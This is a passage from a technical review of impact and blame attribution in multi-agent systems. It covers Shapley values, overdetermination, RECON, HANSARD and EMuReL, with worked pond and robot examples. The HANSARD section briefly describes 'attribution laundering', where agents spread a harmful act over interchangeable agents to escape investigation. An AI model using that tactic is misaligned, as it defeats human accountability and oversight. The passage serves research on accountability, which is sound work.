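The other experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues used a grid on which two actors collect objects from boxes and deliver them. The actors follow instructions from a language model, the Planner, on what to pick up and where to take it. A pink object is worth 180 points and a green one 150. The routes cross coloured cells that impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the cell's colour.

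In the original run, both actors delivered pink objects and the team earned 183.2 points. In the alternative, the second actor was made to disobey and pick up a green object. The Planner then sent that actor to the green delivery point, while the first actor carried on as before. In one sampled version of this alternative, the team earned 199 points, because the second actor lost fewer points on its route, which more than made up for the less valuable object.

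The agent-specific and ordinary state-specific effects did not add up to the total here because of the game's rules. Taking the green route with a pink object, or the pink route with a green object, incurs the full penalties. Changing only the route or only the object therefore increases the penalties, but changing both reduces them. The formula with the reverse effect gave the correct total.

The measure attributed the whole agent-specific effect to the second actor. The first actor scored zero because it didn't react. The Planner did react, but it also scored zero because its instructions change nothing on the grid until an actor carries them out.

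In a second test, the researchers instead changed the Planner's instruction so that it told the second actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same, but this time all of it passed through the second actor's response. Both state-specific effects were zero.

A measure limited to direct changes in the state therefore assigns zero impact to an agent that acts only by instructing or persuading others. Suppose an adviser at the pond catches nothing but persuades the third fisher to take 10 fish instead of 30. The next stock is then 87.5 fish instead of 62.5. If we remove the adviser but hold all three catches fixed, the stock is still 87.5, so the adviser's direct impact is zero, even though the total effect, which includes the change in the third fisher's catch, is 25 fish.

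If the first fisher persuades the third and also takes 10 fish, a direct measure even gets the direction of the first fisher's impact wrong. If the first fisher caught nothing and the others still took 10 each, the stock would be 100 instead of 87.5, so the first fisher seems to have reduced it by 12.5 fish. But without the first fisher there to persuade them, the third would take 30 and the stock would be only 75, so the first fisher's presence increased it by 12.5. An absolute difference is 12.5 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the first fisher reduced or increased the stock.

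EMuReL compares predictions for the next step only, so even with a perfect forward model it would miss the adviser's influence on later catches. MAGIC, by Yu and colleagues, covers several future steps and is better suited to detecting such influence. Even under the agent-specific scores, credit goes to the agent who carries out an instruction. An analyst has to change the action of the agent who gave the instruction to find that agent's effect, as in the second Planner test.

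### Assumptions and computing cost

The decomposition holds in any causal model of this kind, but estimating its parts from a record again requires assumptions such as noise monotonicity. On the grid, Triantafyllou and colleagues knew the true model, and the correct values fell within the standard errors of their estimates. They didn't know the true model for the sepsis simulator, so they repeated that analysis with five other random rankings of the possible states and actions, and the overall patterns remained similar.

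Some of the comparisons also involve behaviour that would hardly ever occur. Two fishers who see that 30 fish are gone would not choose to take 15 each, yet the agent-specific effect depends on the stock that would remain if they did. In Mahale's chain, measuring the second step's direct effect means holding the fourth step at its original choice, which would occur only one time in ten after the second step has changed. Mahale recommends reporting this probability alongside the estimate.

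A range can replace a single estimate when the causal model is unknown. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all causal models consistent with the data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends this to cases where the transition probabilities are also uncertain. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such bounds in their decomposition, which would give each part of the effect as a range.

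The calculations are practical for a few agents and a few dozen steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated each effect from 100 simulated alternatives, in which each agent has to choose again whenever it acts in a new state. On the grid, the language model took more than 90% of each simulation's running time. The number of evaluations needed to divide the agent-specific effect exactly among n agents grows exponentially with n, although an approximation needs only on the order of n(log n)². The work of dividing the state part grows in proportion to the number of steps, and analysts can reduce it by grouping neighbouring steps.

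## Dividing a joint effect among several agents

In the original pond, where the three fishers take 10, 10 and 30 fish, their leave-one-out impacts are 12.5, 12.5 and 37.5, which add up to 62.5. But together the fishers lowered the stock by only 37.5, from the 100 it would have been without fishing to 62.5. Each impact is correct for removing one fisher alone, but the three are not shares of the joint effect.

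The mismatch comes from the cap of 100. A pond with 80 fish left after fishing grows back to 100, so the first 20 fish caught in a season do no lasting harm, and each further fish lowers the next stock by 1.25. Without the first fisher, the other two still take 40, so all 10 of the first fisher's fish count as harmful. The same is true of the second fisher's 10 and the third's 30. Together, the three calculations count all 50 fish as harmful, although the pond could have replaced 20 of them.

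The mismatch also depends on the baseline action. If we replace each catch with the sustainable share of 6⅔, the impacts are about 4.17, 4.17 and 29.17, which add up to 37.5, the effect of replacing all three catches at once. The cap has no effect in these comparisons, so each excess fish adds 1.25 to an agent's impact whatever the others do.

### Shapley values in the pond

With removal as the baseline, the Shapley value divides the 37.5 exactly. Weinberg gives the standard formula, in which φᵢ is agent i's share:

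φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the number of agents, and v(S) is the effect when only the agents in the set S are active. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out agent i. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the pond, v(S) is how far the next stock falls below 100 when only the fishers in S are fishing:

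| Who fishes | Total catch | Next stock | Fall below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| First or second alone | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| First and second | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Third alone | 30 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Third and one other | 40 | 75 | 25 |
| All three | 50 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

Three fishers can arrive in six orders. In each, a fisher's contribution is the extra fall that comes with their arrival:

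| Order of arrival | First fisher | Second fisher | Third fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| First, third, second | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Second, first, third | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Second, third, first | 12.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Third, first, second | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Third, second, first | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **6.25** | **6.25** | **25** |

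The third fisher caught three times as many fish as either of the others but has four times as large a share of the harm, because a catch of 30 always does some harm, while a catch of 10 does harm only if the third fisher has already arrived.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a classic theorem that this division is the only one with three properties. The shares add up to the whole, agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they rise.

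An exact calculation for 20 fishers would cover more than a million sets, so Weinberg's MACIE estimates the average from a random sample of sets. Lu and colleagues describe two variants for teams with a known structure. The Owen value adds agents group by group, and the Myerson value accounts for which agents can communicate. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the risk of an extreme event, compared with a safe baseline, among single actions instead of whole agents.

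### When either agent would have been enough

Suppose the pond has two sluice gates, and leaving either one open overnight drains it. The first two fishers each leave a gate open, and by morning all 100 fish are gone. Closing one gate would have changed nothing, so each of the two has a leave-one-out impact of zero. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient and so none is necessary. The Shapley value assigns 50 fish to each of them, because whichever of the two comes first in the order accounts for the whole loss. The third fisher, who touched neither gate, gets zero.

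*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which a medical answer lost nine points for failing to oppose cannabinoid patches clearly. The penalty applied to every combination of the three agents, including each agent alone, so removing one would not have avoided it. The Shapley value assigns three points to each agent. A method called SLIC, which is meant to express such patterns as a logical rule, produced an incorrect rule in which the penalty depended only on agent B, which would assign all nine points to B.

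Now suppose the pond drains only if both gates are open. Closing either one would have saved all the fish, so each fisher has a leave-one-out impact of 100, and the two add up to twice the loss:

| What drains the pond | Leave-one-out impact, each | Sum | Joint effect | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either open gate | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Only both gates together | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

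*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the second pattern in failures of language-model agents. When a failure requires two bad steps together, each step looks fully responsible if the other stays bad, but irrelevant if the analyst redraws the other at random. The Shapley value assigns half the failure to each step. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces losses by financial agents, also uses Shapley values to split responsibility when two faults were each enough to cause the loss.

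The leave-one-out figures, however, show whether closing one gate would be enough to prevent the harm. Someone who knows only the even split, 50 for each fisher, can't tell.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also distinguishes the two cases. It equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's action alone decided the outcome. If either gate alone can drain the pond, the other gate would have to be closed before one fisher's choice decided the outcome, so k is 1 and each fisher's responsibility is ½. If draining the pond takes both gates, k is 0 and each fisher's responsibility is 1. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total.

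*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends this approach to decisions over many steps. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for two flaws in a leading definition of "cause" changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

### Measuring the effect of groups

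Another way to deal with overdetermination is to measure groups directly. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, measure how much a group restricts another agent's movement on a grid:

effect of group G on agent j = (nⱼ without G − nⱼ) / (nⱼ without G)

Here nⱼ is the number of moves agent j can make without a collision, out of 17 possible moves. "Without G" means every member of the group stays in place. The measure is based on what another agent can still do, so it captures blocking even when the blocking agent changes nothing else.

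In one scenario, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian block the same two moves of another pedestrian. If only one of them had stayed still, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each has an effect of zero alone. Together they remove two moves. The researchers call this a causal responsibility gap, because the group is responsible but no member is. Holding everyone nearby responsible would assign too much responsibility, so their algorithm searches for the smallest groups that have an effect. It tries single agents first, then pairs, then larger groups. It then looks for agents whose effect appears only after it has accounted for the agents already found, and ranks these lower.

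The robot restricted three pedestrians according to the individual measure, but helped restrict all seven according to the group measure. The researchers also ranked agents by how much they restricted each affected agent. Rankings from the group measure correlated with Shapley rankings at 0.93 or higher, while those from the individual measure correlated at between 0.22 and 1 where a comparison was possible. In 750 further simulated cases with eight agents, group effects were strongest when agents were close together and crossed aggressively. The agents didn't learn or react to one another, and George and colleagues did not test the measure on real traffic.

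### Shapley values and incentives

A fair division of past harm can give agents a bad incentive. Triantafyllou and colleagues study how to divide a team's loss among agents with a shared reward, where the loss is the gap between the best possible team result and the actual one. Under the leave-one-out version, an agent's blame is the most it could have increased the team's reward by changing only its own policy.

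In one simulated game, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level. The team earns 1 point per step if enough agents choose the lower level and loses 1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. If one agent on the lower level is enough, each agent could have prevented the whole loss, so the leave-one-out blame adds up to four times the loss. If the team needs two or more, no agent could have helped alone, so the leave-one-out blame adds up to zero. The Shapley values add up to the loss in every version.

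But under the Shapley value, an agent can receive less blame for behaving worse. Suppose robot 1 works at a bench and earns the team 4 points. Robot 2 can do a small job for 1 more point or wait beside a heavy load. Moving the load takes both robots and earns 10 points in total.

| Robot 2's choice | Team's points | Loss compared with 10 | Blame on robot 1 | Blame on robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
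| Does the small job | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Waits beside the load | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

If robot 2 waits, the team scores one point less, but robot 2's blame falls from 2.5 to 0.5 because robot 1 could then have achieved the best result by coming over. So if robot 2 expects robot 1 to stay at the bench, it can reduce its blame by doing something useless. Leave-one-out blame gives the right incentive here, since it assigns robot 2 zero blame for doing the small job and 1 for waiting.

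Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a grid world where one agent can override another. The overriding agent received the least Shapley blame when it performed worse because it had planned for a partner different from its actual one. They prove that no method can avoid this problem while also dividing the whole loss, treating equal contributors equally and assigning no blame to agents who contributed nothing. Their own method, average participation, does not always divide the whole loss. It satisfies a weaker version of the incentive requirement, and the total blame it assigns never exceeds the loss, but that total falls far below the loss when many agents have to coordinate.

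An investigator may have only an estimate of how the agents behave. In tests, using the estimate as if it were exact usually assigned too much blame. Giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence prevents this, but leaves more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grows.

### RECON: dividing harm among robots

RECON, by Rustagi and Saisubramanian, divides joint harm among robots so that each can change its plans separately. For example, several robots carrying large shelves through a narrow warehouse corridor can block it for human workers, even though each robot's plan suits its own task and a single robot would do little or no harm.

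RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors) needs a function that gives the penalty for any joint state of the robots. This penalty depends only on shared features of the environment that the robots can change, such as the sizes and locations of the shelves they move. This excludes features that belong to a single robot, such as its position, and shared features that no robot can change, such as ocean currents.

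RECON finds one robot's part in the harm by comparing the current state with the robot's counterfactual neighbours, which are reachable states that differ only in the changeable shared features that this robot controls. For example, it compares a robot carrying a large shelf with the same robot carrying a small shelf in the same place. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that comparing it with the robot somewhere else would not isolate the effect of carrying large shelves.

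RECON calculates the blame in two steps:

bᵢ = ½ · ( R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′) )

Bᵢ = R(s) · bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ

R(s) is the current joint penalty, and min R(s′) is the lowest penalty among robot i's counterfactual neighbours. R* is the highest penalty possible in any state, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first formula gives a raw score that rises with the harm the robot could have prevented. The second scales the scores so that they add up to the current penalty.

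Suppose the highest possible penalty is 10 and the current penalty is 6. Robot 1 could have cut it to 2, and the other two could have done nothing about it. Ignoring ε:

| Robot | Lowest penalty it could have achieved | Raw score bᵢ | Blame Bᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ½ · (10 + 6 − 2) = 7 | 6 · 7/17 ≈ 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | ½ · (10 + 6 − 6) = 5 | 6 · 5/17 ≈ 1.8 |
| 3 | 6 | ½ · (10 + 6 − 6) = 5 | 6 · 5/17 ≈ 1.8 |

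The two robots that could not have prevented any of the harm together get 59% of the blame. This is because every robot's score includes a constant, R*, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian add to keep each robot's blame between zero and the joint penalty. As a result, a robot that could have prevented all the harm never gets more than twice the blame of one that could have prevented none. In a team of 25 with the same penalties, the 24 helpless robots would get 94% of the blame.

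The constant also determines how blame is divided when an effect is overdetermined. Suppose two robots each block a corridor completely while a third robot works elsewhere. None of them could lower the penalty alone, so all three get the same score and an equal share of the blame. The Shapley value would assign half the blame to each blocking robot and none to the robot working elsewhere.

### How the robots change their plans

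Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task, without considering side effects. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty for these plans. If that penalty exceeds a set tolerance, RECON turns each robot's blame into a penalty in that robot's planning problem, and the robots plan again separately.

To reduce its penalty, a robot chooses only among actions that keep its expected task reward within a set margin of the best. It might take another route that is just as short, but it won't abandon a delivery to keep the corridor clear. Some harm can therefore remain even if every robot replans.

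The blame covers only situations that arise under the original plans, but the new plans can cause harm in other situations. A generalised version of RECON therefore trains a model to predict penalties in other states. One variant also trains on the counterfactual neighbours.

The designer can also save effort by updating only the most-blamed robots. This depends more on how the robots rank by blame than on how much blame each one receives, and RECON ranks the right robot first in the example above.

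### Evidence for RECON

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five maps for each. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots had to keep ingredients away from rubbish bins, and warehouse robots carried shelves through narrow corridors. The penalty grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor added little to the harm done by ten. In a simplified version with a penalty of ln(N + 1), eleven robots cause a penalty of 2.48, but removing any one lowers it by only 0.087. The eleven leave-one-out effects add up to 0.96, less than half the total penalty.

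The researchers compared RECON with robots that ignored side effects, with a version of the difference reward, and with "considerate" rewards, which also account for the effect on others. When half the robots updated their plans, RECON and its generalised versions resulted in less harm than the alternatives in all three settings. For teams of 100, basic RECON took 4 minutes in the underwater setting, compared with 2.9 for the difference reward, and 205 minutes in the kitchen, compared with 174.

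Another test used two TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots. According to the project page, the robots carried boxes to their destinations and incurred a penalty whenever one or both of them carried a box over a marked spot. The layout made it impossible to avoid all the marked spots.

| Method | Share of states that were harmful |
|---|---|
| Ignoring side effects | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
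| Considerate reward | 46.8% |
| Generalised RECON with counterfactual data | 10.3% |

The improvement is large, but the test involved only two robots and one map. One robot on a marked spot was enough to cause a penalty, so the test shows little about how to divide harm that arises only jointly. The test also used a version of RECON with a model trained to predict penalties in new states, and the paper describes no such training for the difference reward. Part of the gap may come from that training rather than the blame formula. The simulations are better evidence for the formula, since basic RECON also outperformed the difference reward there.

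RECON also assumes that the monitor has the harm function, either supplied by a designer or learned from human feedback. And it assumes that each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own actions. The pond breaks this assumption, because each catch leaves fewer fish for the others.

### Responsibility for a probable harm

An agent can also be responsible for making harm more likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the avoidable part of a harm's probability. In its example, two autonomous cars approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one stops. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. Neither brakes, so they crash.

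The calculation needs the probability of a crash when only some cars stick to their actual choice. Mu and Najib assume that the others do whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking:

| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Car 1 raises the probability by 0.48 if it comes first in the order and by 0.8 if it comes second, so its responsibility is the average, 0.64. For car 2, the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, which average 0.24. The total is 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that even two careful cars couldn't have avoided. Car 1 is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The leave-one-out figures would be 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2, more than any probability can be.

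Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the avoidable probability, that equal contributors get equal shares, and that an agent who contributed nothing gets zero. They also claim that an agent's responsibility can't fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, as long as the broader outcome is avoidable. The sluice gates are a counterexample. The first fisher's responsibility is 1 for "the first gate is open" but only ½ for "at least one gate is open", a broader outcome that is still avoidable, because the second fisher shares responsibility for it.

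The paper also proposes agents that subtract a multiple of their responsibility from their reward when choosing what to do. In the worked example, the cars settle on braking with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625. But the formula behind these numbers gives a crash probability of zero when neither car brakes, which contradicts the earlier example. The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments.

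### HANSARD and harm spread over many agents

Agents that expect an investigation could exploit overdetermination deliberately. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, call this "attribution laundering": spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would have made no difference. HANSARD is a proposed design for recording what teams of AI agents do and investigating the harm they cause. It includes a measure of harm that leave-one-out can't assign to individuals, the synergy residual:

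ρ = ( v(all agents) − Σ v(agent i alone) ) / v(all agents)

Here v is how much the probability of the harm falls when investigators replay the recorded run with the given agents suppressed. If one open gate is enough to drain the pond, suppressing one fisher changes nothing and suppressing both prevents the loss, so ρ is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If it takes both gates, suppressing either fisher prevents the loss, so ρ is (1 − 2)/1 = −1. A value near 1 means no agent was decisive alone. A value of zero or less is typical of a chain in which each agent could have prevented the harm.

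The same formula works for the change in the fish stock. With catches of 10, 10 and 30, ρ is (37.5 − 62.5)/37.5, or about −0.67. The numerator, −25, is also the sum of the differences between the fishers' Shapley values and their leave-one-out impacts. Sardianos and colleagues recommend reporting the residual with the Shapley values. Shapley values assign all the harm to individuals, so they don't show how much of it arose from the combination.

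A backup agent creates a related problem. Suppose the first fisher opens a gate, and the second would have opened the other one if the first hadn't. A replay without the first fisher still ends with an empty pond. HANSARD therefore also runs replays that keep the second fisher inactive, as recorded, and these show that the first fisher caused the loss. This doesn't help when both fishers opened gates, because repeating the second fisher's recorded action still opens the second gate.

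Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as a proposed architecture, not a working system. They haven't calibrated the residual, and they note that nobody has studied how it behaves when a team is partly redundant and partly a chain. For example, suppose agent A supplies a password, and agents B and C each use it to delete the same file. Suppressing A prevents the harm, but suppressing B or C alone does not, so the residual ρ is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. It would also be 0 if A had acted alone, so the residual does not reflect the redundancy between B and C. The Shapley values are ⅔ for A and ⅙ each for B and C.

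A high residual isn't evidence of bad intent either, because designers often add interchangeable agents to make a system more reliable. Sardianos and colleagues also cite a study with human participants in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements. HANSARD would therefore report causes, shares of responsibility and legal accountability separately, and leave the verdict to people.

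## Rewarding cooperation with impact in social dilemmas

Designers can also build impact into the rewards that agents learn from. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents collect apples to earn extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment. A designer can add an intrinsic reward based on something else the agents should consider, and train them on a weighted sum of the two. EMuReL's intrinsic reward adds impact to an older method called inequity aversion.

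### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues adapted inequity aversion from an economic model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. Agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(wⱼ − wᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(wᵢ − wⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is agent i's extrinsic reward at the current step, N is the number of agents, and each sum covers the other N − 1 agents. The first penalty, a simple model of envy, applies when others are ahead of agent i, and the second, a simple model of guilt, applies when agent i is ahead of them.

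The comparison uses a smoothed reward w, because agents seldom eat apples at the same step. Each step shrinks the old value by a fixed factor and adds the new reward:

wᵢ = γλ · (previous wᵢ) + rᵢ

γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer sets.

Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an envy weight α of 5 and a guilt weight β of 0.05. If we apply these weights to a single season at the pond with catches of 10, 10 and 30, the third fisher loses 0.05/2 × (20 + 20) = 1 to guilt, while the first loses 5/2 × 20 = 50 to envy, which is five times that fisher's catch.

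Although the guilt weight is small, an agent is penalized for the same apple many times because the penalty uses smoothed reward. An agent that is ahead of everyone loses 0.05 when it eats one more apple, and a little less at each later step while it stays ahead. If the smoothed reward keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next, these penalties add up to 1, the same as the reward for eating the apple.

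Guilt worked well in Cleanup. Groups of five guilty agents found solutions in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the fastest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it makes apples grow for the others to eat. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward. Guilt also had to be common in the group, because free-riders could easily exploit a few guilty agents.

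In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a lot, even when only one agent in five was envious. Agents in these versions of the games can fire a beam that lowers their own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. If a target is 20 ahead in a group of five, hitting it reduces the envious agent's envy penalty by about 5/4 × 20 = 25 at that step. Envious agents therefore punish those who harvest the most, which teaches the group to leave apples on the trees. However, this method wastes a large part of the group's reward on fines.

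### Social influence

EMuReL's other main point of comparison is social influence, by Jaques and colleagues, which rewards an agent for changing what other agents do. Agent k's intrinsic reward is

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first distribution gives agent j's likely next actions after the action agent k actually took. The second is the average of such distributions over every action agent k could have taken. As in COMA, the baseline averages over the agent's own possible actions, but this measure compares another agent's possible actions rather than states of the environment.

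Suppose the first fisher takes 5 or 15 fish equally often, and the second always copies the first. After the first takes 5, the second is certain to take 5, whereas on average the chance is one half, so the divergence is one bit. It is also one bit after the first takes 15, so the first fisher gets the same reward whether it leads the second to show restraint or to overfish.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways, but in their experiments the influence was often useful. In one Cleanup run, the influencing agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether apples had grown outside their view. In a small test with two agents, one could free the other from a box or go on eating apples. An agent trained on its own rewards never opened the box, while an agent rewarded for influence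 opened it in 88% of episodes.

The researchers compared the total rewards in both games with those of inequity aversion. All these agents used A3C, a common training algorithm:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own rewards only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, estimated with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

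In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples. The group's total was then very high, because one fewer harvester made it easier to avoid stripping the field. Jaques and colleagues discarded those runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done. *Gossip Agents* (2026) similarly points out that the beam that takes agents out of play makes the apples last without any voluntary restraint.

### EMuReL's change to the comparison

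EMuReL keeps the formula for inequity aversion but multiplies each fellow's smoothed reward by that fellow's impact before comparing it with the agent's own:

iₖ = −α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(dₖⱼwⱼ − wₖ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(wₖ − dₖⱼwⱼ, 0)

dₖⱼ is the impact of agent j on what agent k sees, estimated with the forward model and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If every impact were 1, this would be ordinary inequity aversion.

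Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi object that inequity aversion depends only on what agents earned, not on what they did to bring about the current state, so a defector and a cooperator with equal rewards are treated the same. They interpret guilt as "social responsibility" and argue that an agent should also feel guilt towards another agent that earned more but contributed little. If two other agents earned the same, the agent should feel more guilt towards the one that contributed less.

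Take five agents with a guilt weight of 0.05, no envy, and smoothed rewards of 4 each. Inequity aversion charges nobody anything. Under EMuReL, a fellow with an impact of 1 also costs the agent nothing, because 4 − 1 × 4 = 0. A fellow with an impact of 0.25 counts as having earned only 1, so the agent pays 0.05/4 × (4 − 1) = 0.0375. The table adds some fellows with other rewards:

| Fellow's smoothed reward | Fellow's impact | Agent's cost, inequity aversion | Agent's cost, EMuReL |
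|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The third row could be a free-rider who has eaten twice as many apples as the agent and changed little else. The free-rider's low impact reduces the agent's reward but not the free-rider's own.

The last two rows could be an agent that has cleaned the river without eating and an agent that has done nothing. EMuReL treats them alike because it multiplies impact by reward, and both rewards are zero. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi wanted to distinguish cooperators from defectors who earn the same, but the formula can't do so when both have earned nothing, so a cleaner's impact counts only if the cleaner also eats.

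### What the reward encourages

In EMuReL, an agent's impact enters the rewards of the other four agents but not its own, so the method doesn't reward agents for having an impact. If an agent starts to clean and its impact rises from 0.25 to 1, the others' guilt penalties towards it shrink, but its own intrinsic reward doesn't change directly.

Self-interest is one possible reason for an agent to clean the river, since it can then walk back to the field and eat some of the apples it has made grow. In EMuReL's Cleanup experiments, agents trained with PPO on their own rewards earned a total of 484. No apples grow until an agent cleans the river, so some of these agents must have cleaned.

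Inequity aversion gives agents a second reason to clean. Cleaning lets the others eat more, which reduces the cleaner's guilt if the cleaner would otherwise be ahead. With five agents and a guilt weight of 0.05, an extra apple for a poorer fellow reduces the agent's guilt penalty by 0.0125 at that step. EMuReL multiplies this reduction by the fellow's impact, so an impact of 0.25 shrinks it to about 0.003. However, under EMuReL the reduction also applies to many fellows who have earned as much as the agent or more, because their scaled rewards are still lower than the agent's own.

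The third possible reason is that EMuReL makes eating less attractive. When an agent's smoothed reward is above the scaled rewards of all its fellows, its guilt simplifies to

guilt = β · wₖ − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ dₖⱼwⱼ

The first term penalizes the agent for its own smoothed reward, and the second reduces that penalty according to what its fellows have earned, weighted by their impact. In the example with four fellows at 4, each with an impact of 0.25, the first term is 0.2 and the reduction is 0.05. If all the impacts fall to zero, the penalty depends only on the agent's own reward. Because impacts never exceed 1, guilt under EMuReL is never lower than under inequity aversion with the same weight. A larger penalty on apples means the agent gives up less by spending time at the river, but also by doing nothing.

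Other features of the formula make the signal less precise. The smoothed reward covers many steps, while the impact covers only the latest one. If a fellow has just eaten five apples and is now crossing bare ground, the low impact of that one step scales down the whole accumulated reward. Impact also depends on what the agent can see. A fellow far outside the 15 × 15 window will usually change little in it, so an agent that has eaten apples can lower its guilt by staying where it sees others being active. In Cleanup, this would often be the apple field. Jaques and colleagues noticed a similar incentive in their own method, where agents earn influence rewards only for fellows in view and so benefit from staying close to them.

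In the pond, by contrast, a large impact means a large catch. With scaled impacts of 0, 0 and 1, the first fisher incurs a guilt penalty of 0.05/2 × 10 = 0.25 towards the second, although both took 10 fish. Neither incurs any penalty towards the third, who took 30. Describing low-impact agents as contributing least assumes that high impact is cooperative, which is true of cleaning a river but not of overfishing.

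### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi compared EMuReL with training on the agents' own rewards, inequity aversion and social influence. In Cleanup, five agents learned with PPO in 15 runs per method. The researchers dropped the best and worst run of each method and averaged the other 13 over the last 192,000 steps. In Harvest, four agents learned with A3C in five runs per method. The totals for inequity aversion and EMuReL come from agents with guilt but no envy. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi give these totals in the preprint:

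| Training | Cleanup total | EMuReL's gain over it | Harvest total | EMuReL's gain over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards only | 484.4 | 36.9% | 622.2 | 10.2% |
| Inequity aversion | 431.7 | 53.6% | 494.7 | 38.6% |
| Social influence | 554.2 | 19.7% | 475.5 | 44.2% |
| EMuReL | 663.2 | – | 685.5 | – |

EMuReL's largest gains are over methods that did worse than the baseline with no intrinsic reward, where agents train only on their own rewards. Inequity aversion scored about 11% below this baseline in Cleanup and about 20% below it in Harvest, and social influence scored about 24% below it in Harvest. The fairest figures for what EMuReL adds are therefore its gains of 19.7% over the next best method in Cleanup and 10.2% over the baseline in Harvest, though the Harvest figure comes from only five runs.

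In Jaques and colleagues' table, inequity aversion tripled the Cleanup total of agents that learned only from their own rewards, and raised the Harvest total by more than half. The training algorithm is probably one reason for the difference in Cleanup. Plain A3C agents earned 89 there, while plain PPO agents earned 484 in the EMuReL experiments, which left less room for an intrinsic reward to raise the total. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues had already found that guilt had a weak effect and envy a much stronger one. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi also trained envious agents, but the guilty version of EMuReL did best.

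The Harvest result also depends on the algorithm. The researchers first trained all four methods there with PPO and got almost identical results, then switched to A3C because earlier papers had reported higher rewards with it. Heemskerk had also found that PPO failed in Harvest, though without tuning its settings, so the similar results may reflect PPO more than the intrinsic rewards. In Cleanup, EMuReL stayed ahead of the other methods only after about 215 million steps. Inequity aversion and plain reward improved quickly at first and then slowed down, so a shorter experiment could have ranked the methods differently, though a single run already took between 10 and 28 days.

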